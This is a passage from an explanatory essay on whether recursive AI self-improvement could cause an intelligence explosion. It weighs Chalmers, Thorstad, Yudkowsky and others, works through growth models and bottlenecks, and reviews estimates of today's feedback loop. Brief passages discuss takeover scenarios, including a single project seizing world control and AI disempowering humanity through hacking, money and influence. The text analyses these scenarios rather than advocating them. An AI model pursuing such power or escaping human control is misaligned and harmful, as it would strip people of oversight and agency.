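This premise contains the step missing from Good's argument. Chalmers supports it with a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its maker can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. Repeating this step leads to superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains are enough.

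Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only over enough generations, perhaps a hundred. He expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers also identifies the thesis as the most promising target for critics of the argument. Greater intelligence might not make a system a better designer, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. When a journal published 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on this thesis.

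### Is intelligence a single quantity?

A machine can be 10% more intelligent than its maker only if intelligence is a quantity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale. Today's models draft contracts better than nearly everyone but are very bad at some things any child can do, so Riemer and Peter think the question of whether humans or machines are more intelligent has no answer.

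Good's machines design successors and need not change themselves. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether a model can change its own weights, the numbers set by training, while it is running. Riemer and Peter also say that it cannot.

Chollet went further in 2017 and denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem covers every possible world, including worlds of pure noise, whereas the actual world is full of patterns.

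His example is a coin of unknown bias. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal if that is the coin's bias and poor otherwise. Another, due to Laplace, starts at 50% and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a few hundred throws, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin and far better on most others. A person does better still, by also noticing when heads and tails alternate. It therefore makes sense to call some methods more general than others.

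Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but his example is an easy case because each method in it does about as well as the previous one, or better, almost everywhere. The example does not show how to rank two systems with different strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) base their objection on this problem in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they accept that it can be more or less general. But there are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One scoring model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give a very different figure. Without a single scale, they write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

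Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires an ability, G, that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G still. It also requires a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming skill and H some form of reasoning. Programming skill is easier to compare between systems than intelligence is, and a system that programs well could plausibly write one that programs better.

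This preserves the structure of the argument but changes its conclusion. Programming skill would explode, along with any other abilities that come with it. Chalmers calls it an open question how much else would increase, and finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI with a broad range of superhuman abilities to keep some weaknesses that people do not have. That outcome would fall short of superintelligence, but it could still include runaway progress in AI design.

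### Does ability lie in the mind or in its surroundings?

Chollet's other main objection is that a mind is only one part of a larger system, which includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not acquire language. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. No person could build an AI alone, because that takes a civilisation, and Chollet concludes that no single AI will be able to build a better one either.

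If he is right, the proportionality thesis fails. Design ability would depend mostly on laboratories, libraries and supply chains, so a better mind in the same surroundings would not be a proportionately better designer.

The most effective reply in Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI is that the same reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would wrongly rule out what humans have achieved. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but humans do. Humans differ little from one another by comparison, so those differences reveal little about what a very different kind of mind could achieve. Yudkowsky also gives the example of the board game Go, which people learned to play well by building up knowledge over many generations. No one could have reinvented that knowledge alone and then beaten the champions, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three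 days by playing against itself.

The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated human culture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games without needing anything from the outside world. AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Yudkowsky accepts some of this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times as fast. He also guesses that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold. He offers no data for either figure. If they are even roughly right, a better mind's surroundings slow it down a great deal without stopping it, and Chollet's objection would then be about the size of the slowdown.

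### Thorstad's case against the growth claim

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against step 4 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and directs nearly all his criticism at the growth that is supposed to follow.

He takes the singularity hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that human history will then take a fundamentally different course. He stresses how much growth this requires. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's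 book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- **Burden of proof.** Growth on this scale is implausible on its face, so its advocates need strong evidence. It is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible.
- **Ideas get harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Machines may be better at fishing, but they face the same pond.
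- **Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. New chips also need mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.
- **Physical limits.** Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
- **Weak returns to computing.** Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and the modelling of protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

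The point about drugs and fishing is the most serious of these because it applies directly to step 4. A small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over dozens of generations.

The evidence of weak returns is less secure than it looks, because it depends on the scale used. Thorstad measures progress in chess and Go by Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had warned that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit the ordinary idea of intelligence. Critics who cite linear growth need a similar restriction, and it is hard to say whether Elo or the odds of winning fits that idea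 better.

#### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences of the hypothesis do not meet the burden he has set. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and so is no evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines.

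He also objects that the thesis is about intelligence, but the example switches to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Even if the thesis is about design ability throughout, the example fails because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms are correct, so the Turing comparison makes the thesis easier to imagine but provides little evidence for it.

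In Bostrom's more detailed account, intelligence grows at a rate equal to *optimization power*, the effort and skill that go into improving the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Thorstad examines the five ways in which Bostrom suggests recalcitrance could stay low. The first three are that engineers might quickly improve the first simulated brain, train a system on a much larger library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why any should lead all the way to superintelligence. The other two are that one clever insight might be enough, and that a machine might cross a threshold past which its general reasoning drives its own improvement. Thorstad replies that these restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

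If optimization power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and linear when recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom makes the even stronger assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that each improvement makes the next one easier. He derives this from Moore's law, by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

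Thorstad rejects both parts of that supposition. Transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and the effort was far from constant, since chipmakers needed about eighteen times as much research to sustain Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. This evidence suggests that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's formula would not give even exponential growth. This is probably the strongest part of the paper, because it uses the same record Bostrom relied on.

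#### What defenders have answered

One answer is that diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion, since machines may gain productivity faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth, by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, already include falling research productivity. He counts this as a concession by the other side, but it also means that his fishing analogy cannot settle the matter without numerical estimates. He does not claim that it can, and concludes only that advocates have not yet justified much confidence in the hypothesis. Showing that an explosion remains possible does not refute that conclusion.

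Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, also applies to Thorstad. He says this is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. However, Yudkowsky largely agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at a roughly linear pace. He blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified machine. If the pace is linear because the remaining discoveries are harder, as Thorstad thinks, machines will face the same difficulty.

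*Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, while accepting that the older arguments needed more than intuition about what a clever machine could do. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, it offers evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth.

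### Would anyone choose to continue?

Even if each generation of machines could design a much better one, somebody or some machine would still have to do it. Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to a singularity into three groups. *Structural* obstacles, such as shrinking gains, mean that no ability amplifies itself. *Correlation* obstacles mean that an ability amplifies itself but brings little else with it. *Manifestation* obstacles, or defeaters, mean that the ability exists but goes unused. Some of these are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Chalmers admits that most feedback loops in nature stop when resources run out, but thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+.

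He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. People might lose interest in building AI+ as it comes closer, or governments might prevent it by law, with money or by force. The machines might also stop, either because their designers made them reluctant to build successors or because they worked out that successors would not be in their interest.

An obvious reply is that a ban must hold everywhere to work. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Similarly, even if other machines were reluctant to create a greater AI, a single AI+ that badly wanted to might be enough. Chalmers accepts this only if that machine comes first, because otherwise other AI+ systems may already be able to stop it.

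The argument is still valid, because every premise includes "absent defeaters", but Chalmers's conclusion is not a forecast. Someone could accept all three premises and still think superintelligence unlikely because they expect people to stop in time.

### If growth is fast but bounded

Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Thorstad agree that physical laws would eventually end the growth. Yudkowsky warns against inferring that bounded growth is harmless, since a supernova is destructive even though its heat is finite. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the existence of a limit. Thorstad, however, expects growth to slow long before any ultimate limit, so what matters is how soon the gains shrink. The table starts with a gain of 10% and reduces each later gain by a fixed share.

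| Each gain is smaller than the last by | Highest level ever reached (start = 1) | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | Never |
| 10% | 2.7 | Never |
| 1% | About 17,000 | 65 |
| 0% | No limit | 49 |

If gains shrink by 1% each generation, returns diminish at every step and growth has a ceiling, but the series still passes a hundred times the starting level only 16 generations later than it would with constant gains. Chalmers's conclusion that there will be AI++ therefore doesn't require hyperbolic growth, and it holds even when growth is bounded, provided that the gains shrink slowly. But if the gains shrink by a tenth each generation, the proportionality thesis fails early and so does the conclusion.

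Some consequences of an intelligence explosion don't even require AI++. Chalmers points out that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the same effects. Thorstad thinks proposals to make AI companies share extreme profits would remain important, though less urgent, if growth were slower.

Other conclusions depend on the growth being sudden. Bostrom argues that superintelligence will probably emerge within minutes, days, months or at most years of human-level AI, and that a single project could then gain control of the world before anyone else caught up. Slower growth gives rivals time to compete and governments time to respond. Thorstad adds that anyone who predicts a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion must show how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money and influencing people, would be enough to destroy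 humanity or permanently disempower it. *Rebooting the singularity* claims that a weak version is nearly as worrying. This is therefore plausible for dangers that come from machines being much more capable than people, but harder to accept for dangers that come from one machine reaching that level long before the others.

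## Under what conditions would self-improvement speed up rather than fade?

An AI system that helps to improve AI adds to the research effort, but each discovery may make the next one harder. Bostrom made an early attempt to weigh these two effects with his ratio of optimisation power (effort) to recalcitrance (difficulty). *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* combines them in a single exponent, which works like φ in Sandberg's growth equation. Percentage growth speeds up only if this exponent is above 1.

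In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. A forecast needs a value for these returns. To estimate one, economists have adapted a model of technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### A simple growth model

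Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same work takes half the computing power. Let R stand for the total research input. In Jones's model:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and the growth rate is a percentage per year. The exponent λ sets how much additional research helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. When λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate for the same number of researchers.

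For growth to stay steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research input therefore produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the *returns to research*.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The extra research multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

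The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | About 6 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 78 months | About 30 years |

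In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, about 81 months after the first doubling. In the bottom row, AI also does all the research, but progress keeps slowing down.

A λ of 1.2 is high, because economists usually assume λ is at most 1. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0.8 would give the same shortening to 0.87. In the model, a higher A gives the laboratory more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

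The accelerating result holds only while nothing else limits progress. In practice, doubling efficiency may not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more figures, which measure how much AI capabilities rise with efficiency and how much research effort rises with capabilities. The product measures the strength of the whole loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. In the simple model, the two extra figures multiply to 1, so the product equals r.

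For self-improvement to go on speeding up as it does in the top row, several conditions would have to hold:

- r is above 1.
- AI can do every task that the research requires.
- Laboratories have enough computing power for experiments.
- Each cycle of research and training can get shorter.
- AI has a reliable signal of what counts as better.
- The software still has room to improve.

### Are the returns to research above 1?

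*Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. As Cunningham and colleagues report, it found that steady progress takes more and more research, which in the model means that β is above zero. They cite two other studies that reached the same conclusion from the history of software and AI algorithms, one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025).

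A positive β, which critics of the singularity hypothesis often cite, does not show that r is below 1. For example, Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in research on computer chips between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count, which makes r about 5.

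This weakens Thorstad's use of the chip record against Bostrom. If transistors had been able to do the research themselves, progress could have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad's other point, that transistor counts do not measure intelligence, still stands.

For AI software, r is much less certain. On a path of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the borderline. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they collect differ widely:

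- Gundlach and co-authors (2025) put the gain in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at 2.5 times a year for the largest models.
- Ho and co-authors (2024) put the gain in pretraining at 3 times a year.
- Whitfill and co-authors (2025) put the gain across the whole process of building a model at 3.5 times a year.
- Ho (2026) puts the gain across the whole process at 10 times a year.

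Research input is uncertain too. Estimates of staff growth at the leading laboratories range from two to three times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. The table shows r for different combinations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research input doubles each year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
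| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are above 1, but that is weak evidence for an explosion. Researchers usually estimate efficiency as the gain in ability that growth in training compute does not explain, so any error about compute becomes an error in A. Outsiders know little about how much compute laboratories have used to train models since 2024. Research input may also have started to grow much faster. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research input has risen steeply as a result, the same progress in software implies a lower r.

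### The work that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. As Thorstad pointed out, the project can never become more than ten times as fast, because people still need ten days for their part however fast the AI becomes. If AI can do 95% of the work, the limit is twenty times. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

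The feedback weakens long before the project reaches that limit. When AI is as fast as people, doubling its speed cuts the project from 100 days to 55, an 82% gain in research speed. Once AI is ten times as fast, doubling its speed again cuts the project from 19 days to 14.5, a gain of only 31%. At that point, r would have to be about 2.6 for acceleration to continue.

Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work stays the same. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that AI will find new ways of working that avoid human bottlenecks, as Indian drug makers did in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper manufacturing processes. But that change took years of trial and negotiation with regulators. Technologik expects the last 5% of a process to include tasks that depend on taste, creativity or bureaucracy.

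A limit of this kind may stop an explosion without making progress slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

#### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader case that friction will dominate. He argues that a runaway loop must be closed, amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects them to lose efficiency as laboratories add agents and computing power.

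Lambert first argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, but users don't always find a model with a lower loss more productive. The best researchers combine many ideas and balance many measures at once. Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which aimed to automate the choice of model designs and settings but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

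Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some still benefit from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. In terms of the growth model, he expects λ to be low when the extra researchers are copies.

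His last friction is that people decide who gets a laboratory's chips and money. He considers this the least important of the three, but doubts that any company would give AI systems billions of dollars of computing power to run experiments without human involvement.

A METR experiment supports the point about parallel agents. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results nearly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to their labour fell much more slowly. This difference would be expected if agents pick the easy improvements and then run out. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence of how later models will do.

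Lambert does not estimate the total loss. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, but how it looks depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score rises by roughly the same number of points each time computing power doubles, so a straight line on the index is compatible with exponential growth in efficiency. Lambert's frictions are good reasons to expect the loop to be weaker than r alone suggests, but they do not show that its strength is below 1.

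### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea before they know whether it works. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into the final training runs of its models and the rest into experiments. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas but the laboratory could test only as many as before, most of the new ideas would have to wait.

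A growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research on fixed hardware if labour can replace computing power. More labour might do this by helping a laboratory choose its experiments better, design smaller ones or notice failures sooner. If research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, the self-improvement loop stops once the chips are fully in use.

In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine how easily laboratories can substitute between labour and computing power by examining how they respond when the relative price of the two changes. A laboratory that can easily replace one with the other should shift its spending towards whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.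 If small experiments are informative, better software lets the same chips run more of them, but it may not help in this way if only experiments near full scale are informative.

For a case between the two extremes, suppose that research effort depends on labour with a weight of one-third and on chips with a weight of two-thirds. The labour weight is based on a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and co-authors that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Doubling the AI workforce while keeping the same chips then raises research effort by only 26%, and r must be above 3 for the loop to sustain itself. These figures are illustrative, because a cost share for training may not apply to all research, and better software might also reduce the computing each experiment needs.

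#### If the number of chips can grow

The simple model keeps hardware fixed, but better AI can also lead to more hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the classic loop, in which AI improves AI software, from loops through other parts of AI development, where AI might, for example, help design better chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, considers what happens if AI also boosts technology and production throughout the economy.

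These loops can combine. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strength of the software loop adds to that of economic loops, in which more capable AI earns money that buys chips and data. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade by itself, but if economic loops added 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself. An AI company can benefit from economic loops long before the whole economy grows faster, because it can spend its own revenue on chips.

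But the economic loops are slower, because people have to build data centres and power supplies. Laboratories also depend on investors who expect future profits. Technologik quotes Amodei's warning that a company which bought a trillion dollars of computing power a year in 2027 could go bankrupt if its growth came a year late. Local opposition is another obstacle, and Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

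### How short can a cycle get?

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A laboratory must design, train and test a model before using it to build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it changes which outcomes are mathematically possible.

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many cycles finish before that date. They do if each cycle takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the cycles instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. Larger gains per cycle cannot make up for this, because finitely many finite gains have a finite total.

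A minimum training time would have the same effect. Suppose the first cycle takes nine months of research and three months of training. AI halves the research time in each new cycle but cannot shorten the training. The cycles then last 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, and approach three months. If each cycle doubles efficiency, progress accelerates at first and then settles into exponential growth, with efficiency doubling every three months, or increasing sixteenfold each year.

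Growth can accelerate even if every improvement cycle takes the same time, as long as each brings a larger percentage gain than the last. For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, the length of the cycles must shrink towards zero. In the simple model, accelerating growth always reaches infinity, but in a model with realistic cycles it usually doesn't.

An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the ordinary code around a language model, within seconds, but redesigning pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The quick cycles change only a small part of the system, so they will probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also advance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that regulators could require laboratories to report their generation times, which seems useful because these are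 easier to define than intelligence.

### Knowing what counts as better

A self-improvement loop also needs a way to distinguish real improvements from changes that only look good. Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't. AI research contains both kinds of problem. A program can measure whether a model trains faster, but it is harder to judge whether a research direction will matter in two years.

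Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why optimists expect AI research to be among the easier fields to automate. Programs can check code, and the experts who could judge the rest already work at the laboratories. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, so a model can generate many mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass a check and use them to train the next model. Optimists hope the result will be a learning method efficient enough to master other fields from little human data.

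Technologik doubts that this last step will go smoothly. It expects AI to be strong at exploiting existing approaches where feedback is plentiful, but is less sure that AI will create new ones.

Even if the sceptics are right, self-improvement might still speed up, but only in some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the *narrow* capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that affect the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at coding, mathematics and algorithm design while progress elsewhere remained slow. Narrow progress might later lead to broader gains, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

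*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further, arguing that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that does well in fields that lack a clear way to rate results. On that view, the software loop could fully meet the growth model's conditions and still fail to reach superintelligence.

### Room left to improve

The amount of training needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten halvings. The early methods were therefore wasteful, but we cannot tell from this drop how much waste remains.

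Self-improvement can be limited when some parts of AI development improve more slowly than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient makes training as a whole only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down until AI can improve the other process too. A few months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

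Data may be another limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Removing bad text from the training set seems to help only once. Ho and co-authors, however, argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress makes better use of the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less. AI could also help build the simulated tasks that laboratories now use to train their models.

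Some improvements also depend on scale. Gundlach and co-authors found that pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from them, no matter how many AI researchers it had.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a plausible alternative explanation for Gundlach and co-authors' result. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their computing power to keep growing. AI working with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs. The result is still a serious reason not to assume that past efficiency gains will continue on fixed hardware, but it doesn't prove that they would stop.

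### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the whole loop's strength. They set r at 1 and assume that doubling a model's efficiency raises its capabilities as much as doubling its training compute, which adds about 4.5 points on the ECI in Epoch AI's data. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the research effort. They put the threshold at 15% more research effort per point, though with compounding it is nearer 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15% to 17%.

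The actual gain is harder to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no speedup, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures the loop has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half the strength needed for self-improvement to speed up.

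A strength below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose growth in staff and chips brings one unit of progress. AI's help with research then adds 0.56 of a unit, that progress adds another 0.31, and so on. The sum approaches 2.3 units, so the loop would eventually more than double the rate of progress. Progress would still fade if staff and chips stopped growing.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and science-fiction author Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If his measure is comparable, the loop's present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and by the same calculation progress would speed up by only 11% to 25%. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

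The choice of productivity figure alone could explain most of the gap between these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions. It also covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the loop would need to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

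An average over 18 months could also hide a recent change that made the loop strong enough. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, it would amount to 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives Naam's other reasons and some replies. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that further progress will take exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress has not yet accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from their own model, in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

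Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at, because both contain many easy discoveries for a researcher who is persistent enough. METR has reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guesses that AI caused most of it. If METR is right, Naam's claim that there is no acceleration is out of date, but the loop's strength could still be below 1.

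Patel's argument would be persuasive if most of the remaining discoveries needed little compute to test. It is weaker for ideas that need a large training run, because persistence cannot replace the chips they require. Garicano and Imas's finding does not establish that self-improvement would fade, because ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1, as happened with computer chips.

More precise measurements of the loop would help, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. Laboratories could at least measure today's loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of how much each new model adds to research, and experiments that give teams different amounts of labour and computing power. In their note for METR,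 Cunningham and Whitfill say that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

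## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence of an acceleration. It draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Most of the staff who worked on it concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of the figure, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also thought that Anthropic's own use of AI had become the main cause of the acceleration.

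AI may not account for all of a doubling in the speed of progress, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or finding a better training method. Part of the evidence for the doubling is public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its cause.

### What METR could see

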